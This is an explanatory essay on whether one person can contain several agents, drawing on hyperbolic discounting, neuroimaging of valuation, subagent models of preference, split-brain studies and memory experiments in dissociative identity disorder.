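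The psychiatrist George Ainslie showed that such changes don't require any change in how a person values things. He found that people and animals tend to value a delayed reward according to a curve called a hyperbola. In its simplest form,

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is what the reward is worth when it arrives, D is the delay, and k measures how impatient the person is.

Suppose the dieter attends a slimming club at six every evening. Having cake at ten at night would be worth 40 to her, and a good result on the scales at six the next day would be worth 100. Let k be 0.1 per hour. At ten, the cake is available at once and the good result is 20 hours away:

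cake: 40 / 1 = 40

good result: 100 / (1 + 0.1 × 20) = 33.3

At eight that morning, both are 14 hours further off:

cake: 40 / (1 + 0.1 × 14) = 16.7

good result: 100 / (1 + 0.1 × 34) = 22.7

So in the morning she prefers the diet and locks the cupboard, and at 10 p.m. she prefers the cake and picks up the telephone. Her preference reverses at about 6:40 p.m., when the two values are equal, even though her formula and her value of k stay the same all day.

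This wouldn't happen if she discounted exponentially, that is, if each extra hour of delay reduced the value of any reward by the same proportion. Suppose 20 hours of delay still cut the value of the good result to 33.3. At eight in the morning, the extra 14 hours would reduce the value of the cake to 18.5 and that of the good result to 15.4. She would prefer the cake all day, so she would never have locked the cupboard.

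Schelling thought that a single agent would need an absurdly steep discount rate to behave like the dieter. Under hyperbolic discounting, the rate is steep only when a reward is close, so one modest value of the discount parameter k can explain both the dieter's resolve in the morning and the lapse in the evening. The reversal is therefore poor evidence for two agents, because we should expect it from one agent who discounts hyperbolically.

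Ainslie nevertheless describes the result as a "limited warfare among successive motivational states", because a person who discounts hyperbolically has good reason not to trust what she will want later. A review of his 2001 book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises his view of the will as a bargaining situation among interests that exist at different times. These interests partly cooperate, but they also compete to be acted on.

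Since the interests of this morning and tonight never meet, it may seem strange that they can bargain. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, describes the process as a person's predictions about herself. The dieter knows that if she has cake tonight, she will probably have it tomorrow as well, so she can treat tonight's choice as settling several nights at once. Using the same numbers, and assuming that tonight settles three nights:

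three slices of cake: 40 + 11.8 + 6.9 = 58.7

three good results: 33.3 + 18.5 + 12.8 = 64.7

She now prefers the diet even at ten at night with the cake within reach. If she tells herself that tonight is an exception because it's her birthday, she is again comparing 40 with 33.3.

This bargaining depends on whether one person expects her choices to form a pattern. It differs from a negotiation between two people because nobody makes an offer, and tonight's interest relies on the same memory and predictions as this morning's. Ainslie's "interests" may be a useful way to keep track of what she wants at different times, but they don't have to be separate systems in her brain.

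Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, offer an explanation of reversals that doesn't require hyperbolic discounting. They suggest that people discount future rewards consistently, but leave out anything beyond the point they have managed to imagine. They assume that imagining the next month in detail takes more attention than imagining the same month a year in advance. At breakfast, the dieter can picture both that evening's cake and what follows from it. At ten that night, the cake takes up so much of her attention that she doesn't imagine weighing herself afterwards.

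Newall and Peacey cite a study in which people finished a story about a man thinking about his future. Heroin addicts looked ahead nine days on average, and a matched comparison group looked ahead 4.7 years. This fits Newall and Peacey's account, although it doesn't show whether short horizons lead to addiction or addiction shortens horizons. Their model doesn't require a second agent. If it is right, the dieter needs to think further ahead, and locking the cupboard is only a substitute for that. However, their paper is theoretical and tests no predictions of its own.

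### Two valuing systems in the scanner, or one?

Brain imaging could support the two-agent view by showing that one part of the brain values immediate rewards and another values delayed ones. Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues reported something like this in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004). They scanned 14 people while they chose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the delays from none to six weeks.

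Several areas, including the ventral striatum and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was available that day. Other areas, in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, were active whatever the delay. When people could have had money that day but chose to wait, the second group of areas was relatively more active than the first. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system and a more patient one compete to control the choice. If so, the dieter's two sides might correspond to different areas of the brain.

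But the results had another possible explanation. People usually value money more when they can have it now. An area that tracked only how much a person valued her options would therefore be more active when one of them was immediate, even if it responded to delayed rewards in the same way.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007). They scanned ten people who chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum later. The immediate option never changed, so it couldn't explain changes in brain activity from one choice to the next. The later sum varied from $20.25 to $110, and the delay from six hours to 180 days. Kable and Glimcher used each person's choices to estimate her k, then calculated how much each delayed sum was worth to her.

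Kable and Glimcher found that activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value a person placed on a delayed reward, as revealed by her choices. These are among the areas that McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system. If these areas formed such a system, their activity should decline faster with delay than the value revealed by her choices, because the patient system would also influence those choices. Instead, the two declined at about the same rate.

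Both samples were small, but most later studies fit more easily with a single valuing system that other brain areas can influence. In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) scanned 37 dieters as they decided which foods to eat. In the 19 with good self-control, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected both how tasty and how healthy the food was. In the other 18 it reflected only taste. An area in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people controlled themselves, and seemed to act by changing the signal in the ventromedial area.

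Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010), in *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex. Disrupting the left side made people choose immediate rewards more often, but it didn't change how attractive they said the rewards were. So the lateral prefrontal cortex has a distinct role, as McClure and colleagues thought, but that role may be to help people act on their valuations rather than to produce a rival set of valuations.

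A single value signal looks much like the referee that Schelling thought his troubled traveller lacked, which is some evidence, though not proof, that the dieter is one agent. The signal might be where two subagents' demands are combined. A shop owned by two people who disagree still puts one price on each item, and someone who saw only the price tags couldn't tell how many owners there were. But even a clean division into two valuing systems would not have established two agents, because a valuation is only one of the things an agent needs.

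### A committee in which everyone has a veto

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* argues for subagents from the mathematics of preference. Theorists often model an agent as having a utility function, which assigns each option a number, and as preferring the option with the higher number. They usually justify this by arguing that an agent without a utility function will waste resources. For example, if a dieter would pay a penny to swap crackers for fruit, another to swap fruit for cake, and a third to swap cake for crackers, she could keep repeating these swaps until she had no pennies left.

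Wentworth pointed out that preferences can fail to fit a utility function without going in circles, because some of them may be missing. His examples involve pizza toppings, but a snack will do. Imagine that the dieter's choices are made by a committee of two members, one who cares about weight and one who cares about taste. They rate three snacks as follows:

| | Weight member | Taste member |
|---|---|---|
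| Crackers | 2 | 1 |
| Fruit salad | 3 | 2 |
| Cake | 1 | 3 |

The dieter swaps one snack for another only if neither member objects. She will swap crackers for fruit salad, which both members rate higher. She will never swap either of these for cake, because the weight member vetoes it. If she starts with cake, she keeps it, because the taste member vetoes giving it up.

Suppose a woman prefers fruit salad to crackers but has no preference between cake and either of them. No utility function describes her preferences. If having no preference between two snacks meant that they had equal utility, crackers and fruit salad would both have the same utility as cake, and she wouldn't prefer one to the other. A committee of subagents describes her easily, and Wentworth argued that the same is true of any system that has a finite number of options and whose preferences don't go in circles. People's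 choices often depend on what they already have or how they got there, and he took this as a reason to think that people contain many subagents.

The argument shows that a committee can represent such preferences, but a person could have them without containing a committee. She might dislike change, or refuse to compare snacks that are very different. The committee model also predicts the wrong kind of conflict for the dieter on the telephone. If members have vetoes, the person sticks with what she has, but the dieter puts the cake out of reach and then tries to get it back. The veto might pass from one member to the other during the day, but then that change would explain most of her behavior.

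Wentworth later changed his mind about part of this. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and a co-author argue that the members of such a committee would do better to make a deal. Suppose that over many days the dieter ends up with crackers 30 per cent of the time, fruit salad 30 per cent and cake 40 per cent. The weight member agrees to allow some swaps from crackers to cake, and in return the taste member agrees to allow some swaps from cake to fruit salad. If they choose the probabilities so that cake still comes up 40 per cent of the time, the only overall effect is that she has fruit salad more often and crackers less. With crackers at 20 per cent and fruit salad at 40, the averages are:

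weight member: 1.9 before the deal, 2.0 after

taste member: 2.1 before the deal, 2.2 after

Both members gain from such a deal. The essay argues that after enough of these deals, the committee will behave as if it had one utility function, and that an observer will see a single agent with no gaps in its preferences.

The deal depends on strong assumptions. The members have to expect the same offers in future, because otherwise they may disagree about the probabilities, and they have to be able to keep their promises, which Schelling's alternating selves would find hard. But if the argument is even roughly right, conflict is an unreliable sign of subagents, because a single agent can be full of conflict and two subagents who had made such a deal would show none.

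### One process that doesn't add up

Gordon Worley rejects subagents altogether. He regards the psyche as one process with inconsistent preferences, and compares it to a box of gears that sometimes turn together and sometimes grind against each other. For many years he felt like a rider trying to steer an elephant with ideas of its own. As he thought more about how the parts of a system affect each other, the rider and the elephant stopped feeling like two things.

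Worley accepts that many people benefit from treating themselves as a family of subagents, as in internal family systems therapy. He explains this by comparing subagents to theatrical masks. An actor who puts on a mask may seem to become someone else, but the mask only brings out some of what was already in him. Similarly, speaking as "the part that wants cake" lets a dieter attend to a group of preferences that her other preferences usually drown out. The part may give good advice, and even help predict what she does, without being a separate thing that exists when she isn't speaking for it.

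His evidence is mostly introspective, and feeling whole is no better evidence for one agent than feeling divided is for two. He also doesn't say what would distinguish a box of grinding gears from a box of small agents. But his description fits everything in the dieter's case so far. It is also simpler, since everyone who believes in subagents already accepts that there are conflicting preferences.

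### What conflict leaves out

The dieter's conflict shows that she has at least two motives, that neither always wins, and perhaps that her way of valuing the future is unstable. To show that these motives belong to two agents, one would also have to find a separate pursuit behind each. Two doctors who disagree about a patient can make different plans at the same time. If one leaves the room, he still wants what he wanted before, and if a nurse blocks his first plan, he can try another. By contrast, one doctor who can't decide has two opinions but only one capacity to plan, which she uses first for one opinion and then for the other.

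Evidence of a second agent in the dieter would have to look something like this. At ten at night she decides she wants the cake and tries to ring her friend for the key, but she keeps dialling the wrong number. She saves the number so that she only has to press one button, then finds she has left the phone at work. The next night she has the phone, but she picks a quarrel with her friend before she can ask for the key. On evenings when there is no cake in the cupboard, she never misdials, forgets the phone or quarrels. She is sincerely puzzled and doesn't remember planning any of it.

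A few such evenings could be coincidence, or the result of tiredness or nerves. But if the obstacles kept changing to block whatever she tried next, it would be hard to explain them as one agent's mixed feelings. Something in her would be working to keep her from the cake while she worked to get it, and it would have plans she didn't know about.

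## Are there two agents in a split brain, or several in dissociative identity disorder?

The best-known candidates for having a second agent of this kind are split-brain patients. These are people in whom a surgeon has cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves, or hemispheres, of the brain. The operation, called a callosotomy, is now rare and is meant to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading from one hemisphere to the other. Surgeons first performed it in the early 1940s, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*.

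### What the patient says and what she draws

Each hemisphere receives information from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere controls speech. In the classic experiment, a split-brain patient stares at the middle of a screen while the experimenter flashes the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, too briefly for her eyes to move. "Hot" therefore reaches only her right hemisphere and "dog" only her left. If the experimenter asks what she saw, she says "dog". If he asks her to draw what she saw with her left hand, she draws a fire. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) states that patients never report a hot dog, although each hemisphere has processed its own word correctly.

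Touch gives similar results. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that when a patient closes her eyes and someone puts a comb in her left hand, she can't say what it is, but if told to use it, she combs her hair.

A patient known as Joe played a guessing game with himself. The experimenters flashed a digit on his left, and he guessed aloud what it was. After each guess, his left hand pointed up for a higher number or down for a lower one, until he said the right digit. This looks like two agents communicating, one who knows the answer and one who can speak. But de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Split-Brain* that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it, and that guessing helped him find the word.

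Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients report feeling unchanged by the operation and, apart from some odd incidents soon after it, behave normally around other people. It would be surprising if a second agent had existed in each of them for decades and almost never made itself known.

### Two thinkers

Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient has two minds, two streams of consciousness and two centres of intentional agency, but is still one person. She defends this view in a 2018 book and summarises it in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* on The Brains Blog.

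Schechter's argument starts from the view that a thinker is a system that thinks, rather than an animal that can think. On the animal definition, biology would settle the number and each patient would be one thinker. Schechter takes thinking to consist of certain causal processes. For example, part of what makes something a perception is that it tends to cause beliefs. Beliefs also cause perceptions, but usually by way of an action, as when someone who believes that her hairbrush is under the bed looks there and then sees it. Schechter thinks a mental state is a belief or a perception because of how it interacts directly with other states, without outward action and perception in between.

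After split-brain surgery, most direct interaction takes place within each hemisphere rather than between the two. A patient who has seen a picture of a key on her left can't say "key", but she can pick out the picture with her left hand. If she then watches her hand choose it, she says "key". The information has passed from one hemisphere to the other because she saw what her hand did. Researchers call this cross-cueing, and two separate people would share what they know in the same way.

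Schechter counts two systems as two thinkers only if they meet two requirements. First, their states generally can't interact in the direct ways that define perceiving, believing and deciding. For example, a perception in one system doesn't produce the corresponding judgement in the other. It isn't enough that a desire in one doesn't cause a belief in the other, since desires aren't supposed to cause beliefs directly even within one mind. Second, each system must be complex enough to be a thinker by itself. This excludes the visual system, however closed off it is, because it can't desire or decide anything.

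The complexity requirement affects where she draws the borders. Her two candidates are R, which is the whole patient except for the left hemisphere, and L, which is the whole patient except for the right. Each closely resembles a person who has had one hemisphere removed, and everyone already accepts that such a person is a thinker. No one has observed a hemisphere alone, without the rest of a brain and body, thinking. But R and L share a brainstem, a heart and both legs, and because they overlap, this division isn't a partition in the usual sense.

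The account also explains how the operation could create a second thinker rather than reveal one that was already there. In someone with an intact corpus callosum, what reaches one hemisphere reliably leads to judgements in the other, so the hemispheres do not meet the interaction requirement for separate thinkers. The dieter has not had the operation, so her brain gives no support to the idea that her craving sits in one hemisphere and her resolve in the other.

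Schechter thinks R and L could be exactly alike, even in their character and desires, and still be two thinkers, as identical twins are.

### Is the left hand trying to do something?

Two thinkers are two agents only if each also acts in pursuit of goals. The best evidence that both do so in a split brain comes from an unusual kind of cross-cueing, which Godfrey-Smith describes in a review of Schechter's *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains*. Experimenters showed something to the right hemisphere to see whether the patient could describe it aloud. Several patients used a finger of the left hand to write on the back of the right, which seemed to pass on the answer. In at least one case the experimenter noticed and said, "Don't write!"

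A sceptic could say that the hand moves compulsively. People with an anarchic hand, which can occur without a split brain, find one hand doing things they didn't intend, and Schechter doubts that such movements are intentional. Godfrey-Smith considers this reply but thinks the writing is too well suited to its purpose to be compulsive. If the finger merely had to express what the right hemisphere had recognised, it could have written on the table or the left leg, but it wrote on the one nearby surface from which the left hemisphere could feel the letters.

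The dorsolateral circuit in a trained rat can only strengthen or weaken old responses, whereas these patients seem to have found a new method for an unfamiliar task. The evidence would be even stronger if, when the patients were told to stop using the finger, the answer regularly got across some other way, as in the case of the dieter whose obstacles keep changing.

The two systems also seem to get in each other's way. Schechter says that in quite a number of cases one of them seems annoyed by what the other is doing. A reader of her post remembered a patient who had to sit on one hand while he read, because it kept trying to take the book away. R may have been bored, or the hand may have been grabbing whatever was near it.

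### Where does one thinker stop?

In a comment on the post, Luke Roelofs asked Schechter how she would define direct interaction. A definition that excludes any interaction that passes through the body may exclude too much. On some theories, a person recognises that she is afraid only by sensing changes in her own heartbeat or face. Her perception of a bear and her thought that she is afraid would then interact only indirectly, so an ordinary frightened person might contain two thinkers.

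Schechter replied that indirect interaction is common within a single mind, so finding it shows nothing by itself. The system that perceives the bear would first have to be able to think without the system that has the thought about fear. Such a system would have its own perceptions, beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to believe that in an intact brain it would interact with the rest of the person only through her body.

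Direct interaction between two systems doesn't prove that they are one thinker. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins whose brains are linked at the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Some evidence suggests that Krista, with her eyes shut, can see an object Tatiana is looking at. The twins may in a sense share the use of an eye, or Tatiana's experience may directly cause Krista's. Schechter thinks the girls are two thinkers either way, although their minds would not be wholly separate if the second explanation were right. Roelofs raised the possibility that a device might one day do the same for two people with separate heads.

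So two minds can have a little direct interaction, and the parts of one mind can interact extensively by indirect means. The number of thinkers depends on whether direct interaction is systematic enough, but Schechter doesn't give a threshold. The lack of a threshold matters less for the Hogans, who have two heads and two histories, than it would for two systems inside one skull.

Roelofs also asked how to decide which parts of the body and brain belong to R and which to L, and answered that a part can belong to a thinker in different senses. If only R could feel and move the left hand, it would be R's hand when explaining what it did. But it would also be L's in another sense, because handcuffing it to a table would keep them both in the room, and an infection in it could kill them both. The same goes for parts of the brain. Some deep structures might belong more to R than to L, and even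 parts of the left hemisphere might belong to R.

This seems to require knowing who R and L are before finding out which parts they have. Schechter accepts that researchers start with a rough physical boundary, look at the behaviour, and then revise the boundary. She adds that everyone who hears about the strange behaviour of split-brain patients also hears that a surgeon has separated two large objects in their heads. The operation suggests which two systems to consider. An intact brain offers no comparable starting point for identifying a subagent, such as the supposed owner of the dieter's craving.

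### One person

If there are two thinkers, it is odd that neither complains about the other. In another post on The Brains Blog, Schechter observes that patients use "I" for everything they do. A patient may say that she didn't mean to do what her left hand did, or that she must have done it unconsciously, but she never says that someone else did it. On Schechter's view, L is the one speaking, and L does not know that R exists.

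She thinks this is to be expected. People ordinarily tell themselves apart from others because each of them can feel and move only one body. R and L share a body, so neither can use it to tell itself apart from the other. L will sometimes find that it has done something it didn't intend, but so do people who struggle with an addiction, and they wonder what is wrong with them rather than whether someone else is acting. Split-brain patients also had years of seizures they couldn't control, and they know they have had brain surgery, which gives them another explanation for anything strange.

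Schechter uses this inability to argue that the two thinkers are one person. She says that a person must be able to think of themselves as the object of other people's thoughts. R and L can each do this with respect to their doctors but not with respect to each other, so R can't be embarrassed in front of L, for example. She concludes that they can't live together as two persons do, and that they make up one person between them.

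On this argument, there is only one person but there are still two agents. Because she expects two thinkers to describe themselves just as one would, her view is hard to test through what patients say about themselves, and the case for two agents has to rest on what patients can do.

### One mind, two minds or neither

Philosophers have proposed about half a dozen answers since Thomas Nagel's *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness* (1971). Some hold that only the left hemisphere supports a conscious mind and that the right works automatically. The handwriting cases count against this, since they suggest that something mind-like directs the left hand. Others hold that the patient has one mind that has become disorganised, so she can't always use in one way what she knows in another.

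A third answer is that the number of minds changes, so that the patient has one at home and two during an experiment that sends different information to each hemisphere. Schechter thinks this implausible because the hemispheres are just as disconnected at home as in the laboratory. Godfrey-Smith is more sympathetic. If a mind is a pattern of activity, it could form or divide quickly. But something other than the callosum would have to hold the single pattern together at home. The obvious candidate is the patient's surroundings, which give both hemispheres much the same information as she moves her eyes and turns her head. The switching view therefore seems to require that part of a mind can lie outside the body, which many philosophers would find harder to accept than a patient with two minds.

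Partial unity, which Michael Lockwood discussed in 1989, is stranger. Take a patient who feels anxious, sees a dog on her right and sees a fire on her left. Call the anxiety *E*1, the sight of the dog *E*2 and the sight of the fire *E*3. Suppose that she experiences *E*1 together with *E*2, and *E*1 together with *E*3, but that nobody experiences *E*2 together with *E*3. Normally one could count subjects by sorting experiences into groups, so that any two in the same group occur together and no two in different groups do. Here that can't be done:

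{*E*1, *E*2, *E*3} wrongly puts *E*2 with *E*3

{*E*1, *E*2} and {*E*3} wrongly separates *E*1 from *E*3

{*E*1, *E*3} and {*E*2} wrongly separates *E*1 from *E*2

Separating all three would be even worse. One could let the groups overlap and say there are two subjects who share one anxiety. Or one could say there is no whole number of subjects. De Haan and colleagues trace this idea to Nagel and John Perry, and give the example of one and a half points of view.

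Anxiety is a natural choice for *E*1 because the operation spares deeper structures, many of which are important in emotion. When an experimenter shows a distressing picture to the right hemisphere, the patient often sounds distressed, although she can't say what she saw. But Schechter points out that the pictures in the best-known studies were powerful enough to make people laugh aloud or jerk back in their chairs. L could notice the laugh and conclude that there had been a funny picture, as someone sitting beside the patient could. There would then be two separate instances of amusement, one caused by the other. Schechter accepts that hormones and other subtle bodily changes probably connect the two systems more closely than this, but few experiments have studied emotion in these patients.

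The disagreement here is mostly about conscious subjects, and an agent need not be conscious. Still, partial unity can apply to agents too. Two systems might share some goals and decisions but not others, in which case there may be no definite answer to how many agents there are.

### Which hand can answer?

The case for two agents weakened when some patients did not respond as textbooks predicted. *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) reported on two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. As expected, they couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But using either hand or speech, they could report that something had appeared on either side, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance. On the usual account, they should have needed the left hand to respond to something on the left.

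de Haan and colleagues describe a further result from this work. One patient was better at matching pictures to each other when they appeared on the left, and better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right. This suggests that the hemispheres have different skills. But it made no difference whether the patient answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. What the patient perceived seemed divided, but control of the body did not. Pinto and colleagues conclude that a split-brain patient is one conscious agent whose perception is split.

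De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto, Schechter and several other participants in the dispute, agree that the evidence can't settle whether consciousness is divided. They describe three ways the hemispheres could coordinate without a corpus callosum. Signals may cross through deeper structures that surgery left intact. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, especially the upper arm, although nobody has shown that it can direct that hand purposefully by itself. And patients have had years to learn subtle cues, such as a tiny movement of the eyes or face, from which one hemisphere could work out where the other had seen a light.

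These explanations have different consequences for the number of agents. Two cooperating agents would use cross-cueing, whereas a connection deep in the brain might let perceptions in one hemisphere directly cause judgements in the other. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that a split-brain patient failed to combine visual information automatically across the two sides but could still do so deliberately, and interprets this as support for a single conscious mind. But deliberate combination leaves more time for cues to pass, so the finding doesn't rule out two agents who are good at helping each other.

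De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which the patient freely chooses one of four options and indicates her choice by imagining something, such as a particular activity. A scanner would then try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two agents who chose at random, and independently, would agree a quarter of the time. The probability that they would agree ten times in a row is

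(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

Regular disagreement would be strong evidence that decisions occur separately in each hemisphere. Regular agreement would be harder to interpret, because R and L have the same past and may have the same favourites. The test measures decisions, which matter more for counting agents than the ability to name a picture.

### One centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues recently tested four new patients. Surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum in three, NR, TJ and LJ. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon had intended to do the same but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of the splenium, the rearmost part of the callosum. Because the splenium carries visual information, the researchers expected BT's hemispheres to share what he saw but not what he touched.

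The experimenters compared tasks that needed only one hemisphere with similar tasks that needed both. For example, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger and asked her to show the place on the same hand or the matching place on the other hand. The table gives the number of correct answers out of total attempts.

| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
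| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |
| Show a touch on the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Show a touch on the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

The three patients with complete cuts did well on tasks within one hemisphere and badly on tasks across hemispheres, while BT did well on everything. TJ attempted only one object with her left hand because she insisted that she felt nothing in it, yet she could use that hand to show exactly where the experimenter had touched it. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks, her right hand couldn't even arrange them in a square, and she said there must be something wrong with her eyesight. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly.

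Bekir and colleagues say that they found no sign of the unified control of the body that Pinto and colleagues had reported. TJ's score of 4 out of 30 is hard to reconcile with one agent who can use any information to guide either hand. But the patients answered the visual task only in speech, so it didn't test whether they could respond with either hand to something on the left. NR and TJ had trouble saying what was on their left, which seems to conflict with Pinto and colleagues' results, but the two patients had only eight attempts between them.

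Some of the samples are tiny. NR named three of five objects with his left hand, which the researchers classify as a failure because someone guessing among five objects would do at least as well about 6 per cent of the time. BT named four, which they classify as a success, so one more correct answer would have changed NR's classification. The argument for disconnection is stronger in NR's touch task, and strongest in the other two patients.

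Brain imaging of the same group shows a similar contrast. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, measured how closely activity in different areas rose and fell together. This coordination between hemispheres broke down widely after a complete cut but remained widespread in patients with some fibres left, including BT. According to an account of the work in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events*, simulated cuts in healthy brains suggest that the deeper connections can't support such coordination by themselves. But they may support some of it, since *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes a patient in whom certain networks still spanned both hemispheres after a complete cut.

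If a centimetre of fibres is enough, we can't infer the number of agents from how much tissue a surgeon has cut. Counting the fibres between BT's hemispheres would group him with the split-brain patients, while measuring the hemispheres' shared activity would group him with people who had never had surgery. Simon's idea of dividing a system where its interactions are weakest would therefore give different answers for the same brain, depending on the measure used. Schechter's criterion gives more weight to what the links do. BT's left hemisphere seems to form judgements about what his right hemisphere perceives, so on her view he is probably one thinker.

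Integration may require a minimum number of remaining fibres. Another patient, JKN, also kept part of the splenium but had some disconnection, perhaps because his remnant was smaller. Four patients are too few to show whether integration appears suddenly once enough fibres remain or increases gradually. If it appears suddenly, a few fibres could make the difference between one thinker and two, whereas a gradual increase could leave some patients in between, making partial unity more than a theoretical possibility.

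The number of thinkers might also change over time. Some earlier patients with only the splenium intact couldn't transfer certain kinds of information between hemispheres when doctors tested them two to six months after surgery. The researchers first tested BT almost six years after his operation, and they think his brain had probably reorganised by then to send signals along new routes through the surviving fibres. If so, BT may have been two thinkers who gradually became one without either noticing. But nobody tested him soon after the operation, so he may never have been divided. People born without a corpus callosum often have no disconnection either, apparently because their brains organise themselves differently from the start.

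Michael Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez that the result could be direct evidence about what a unified consciousness needs. That claims more than the tests show. They show that information reaches the parts of the brain BT uses to answer questions, which is good evidence against two agents of Schechter's kind, but they don't measure how many points of view he has.

### Identities without a cut

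A person with dissociative identity disorder reports at least two identities that perceive and think about the world differently, and she has memory gaps that ordinary forgetting can't explain. Her brain hasn't been surgically divided, and the proposed division is based on what she remembers and how she describes herself. The identities are usually supposed to take turns, like Schelling's selves, whereas R and L would be active at the same time. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* points out that a split-brain patient whose hand makes unwanted movements doesn't report another personality.

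The main reason for thinking the identities are separate systems is that one may seem unable to remember what another has done. Two case studies appeared to confirm this. In one, a 31-year-old patient reported no memories of abuse, but when she took on the identity of a nine-year-old, she reported memories of abuse and none of the recent past. However, a person can fail to report a memory that she could retrieve.

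Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, used a method that doesn't rely on such reports. Patients answered questions about their lives, such as their favourite food and best friend's name, once in each of two identities. Two weeks later, in the identity that claimed not to know the other's answers, they learned three new words and then had to press "yes" when one of these appeared on a screen and "no" for any other word. The other words included some of the answers each identity had given. People are usually slower to press "no" for words they recognise as personally meaningful. If the patients had no access to the other identity's answers, they should have rejected those answers as quickly as irrelevant words.

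Nine patients with dissociative identity disorder took an average of 462 milliseconds to reject irrelevant words and 487 to reject the other identity's words, which was close to the 491 they took for words from the identity they were in. Healthy people, for whom the "other identity" words were just more irrelevant words, took 449 and 452 milliseconds. So the patients apparently recognised information they said they didn't have.

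The evidence is less decisive than these averages suggest. With so few patients, even the delay for words from their own current identity wasn't statistically significant. Amateur actors who pretended to have the disorder and tried to hide what they recognised also slowed down, from 471 to 497 milliseconds. So we can't tell from reaction times whether a patient sincerely believes that she has forgotten or is pretending.

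A later experiment did distinguish them. In *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021) read patients one story while they were in one identity and a different story while they were in another. The stories were about everyday events, such as feeding ducks in a park, and the patients repeated each sentence as if it were happening to them. About 45 minutes later, the researchers tested the patients' memory in the identity that had heard the first story.

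All 12 patients said they had no memory of what had happened in the other identity. But on a recognition test, they picked out 35 per cent of the sentences from the other identity's story, compared with 67 per cent from their own. Actors pretending to have the disorder picked out 1 per cent of the other story, and people who had never heard it picked out 2 per cent. People who had heard both stories without any change of identity recognised 88 per cent of the second. The patients rarely claimed to recognise sentences from neither story, so they can't just have been guessing.

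These patients resembled neither people who lacked the information nor people who were hiding it. Marsh and colleagues think the amnesia may have more to do with how the patients perceive their memory than with what it contains. The gap between 35 and 67 per cent might mean that the other identity's memories are in fact harder to reach, or that patients were reluctant to say yes to a sentence they took to be about somebody else.

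Earlier experiments had found similar transfer between identities for lists of words, including unpleasant ones. In another experiment, patients learned in one identity to associate neutral words with something good or bad, and the association still affected them in the other identity. In the experiment with stories, patients consciously recognised the sentences, so the transfer there wasn't limited to implicit memory, which affects behaviour without a person's awareness. Huntjens and colleagues think that even if only implicit memory transferred, this wouldn't save the idea of separate memory systems, some versions of which say that even skills and habits stay with one identity.

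The identities therefore seem to fail Schechter's requirement about interaction, because what one identity hears affects what the other recognises without any outward behaviour to carry the information. Each identity may well satisfy the requirement about complexity, since each can hold a conversation, answer a questionnaire and follow instructions, but that is because the whole person can. The Hogan twins show that a little direct interaction wouldn't be enough to make two thinkers one. However, the twins have two bodies and each can act while the other does something else, which would be a reason to count them separately even if they shared far more.

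Separate lists of what each identity knows would help predict what a patient with dissociative identity disorder says about her own memory. They would be less useful for predicting which sentences she recognises or how quickly she presses a button. A single list would predict these better, combined with the assumption that she often doesn't believe she knows what is on it.

Shared memory removes a reason for thinking that there are several agents, but it doesn't prove that there is only one, since two doctors with the same notes are still two. Better evidence for several agents would be an identity that keeps pursuing its own aims while another is in control, for instance by interfering with a plan it dislikes and trying something else when that fails. The experiments by Huntjens and colleagues and Marsh and colleagues couldn't have found this, because they included only patients who could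 switch identities on request and excluded those in whom a further identity interfered with the test.

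## How many divisions of one brain fit the evidence equally well?

The dispute over split-brain patients begins with two agreed candidates, because a surgeon has separated the hemispheres. An intact brain has had no such separation, yet people often say that everyone has a left-brain mind and a right-brain mind. In *Overlapping Minds*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky replied that anyone who accepts those two minds must also accept a front-brain mind and a back-brain mind, each containing half of the left-brain mind and half of the right-brain mind.

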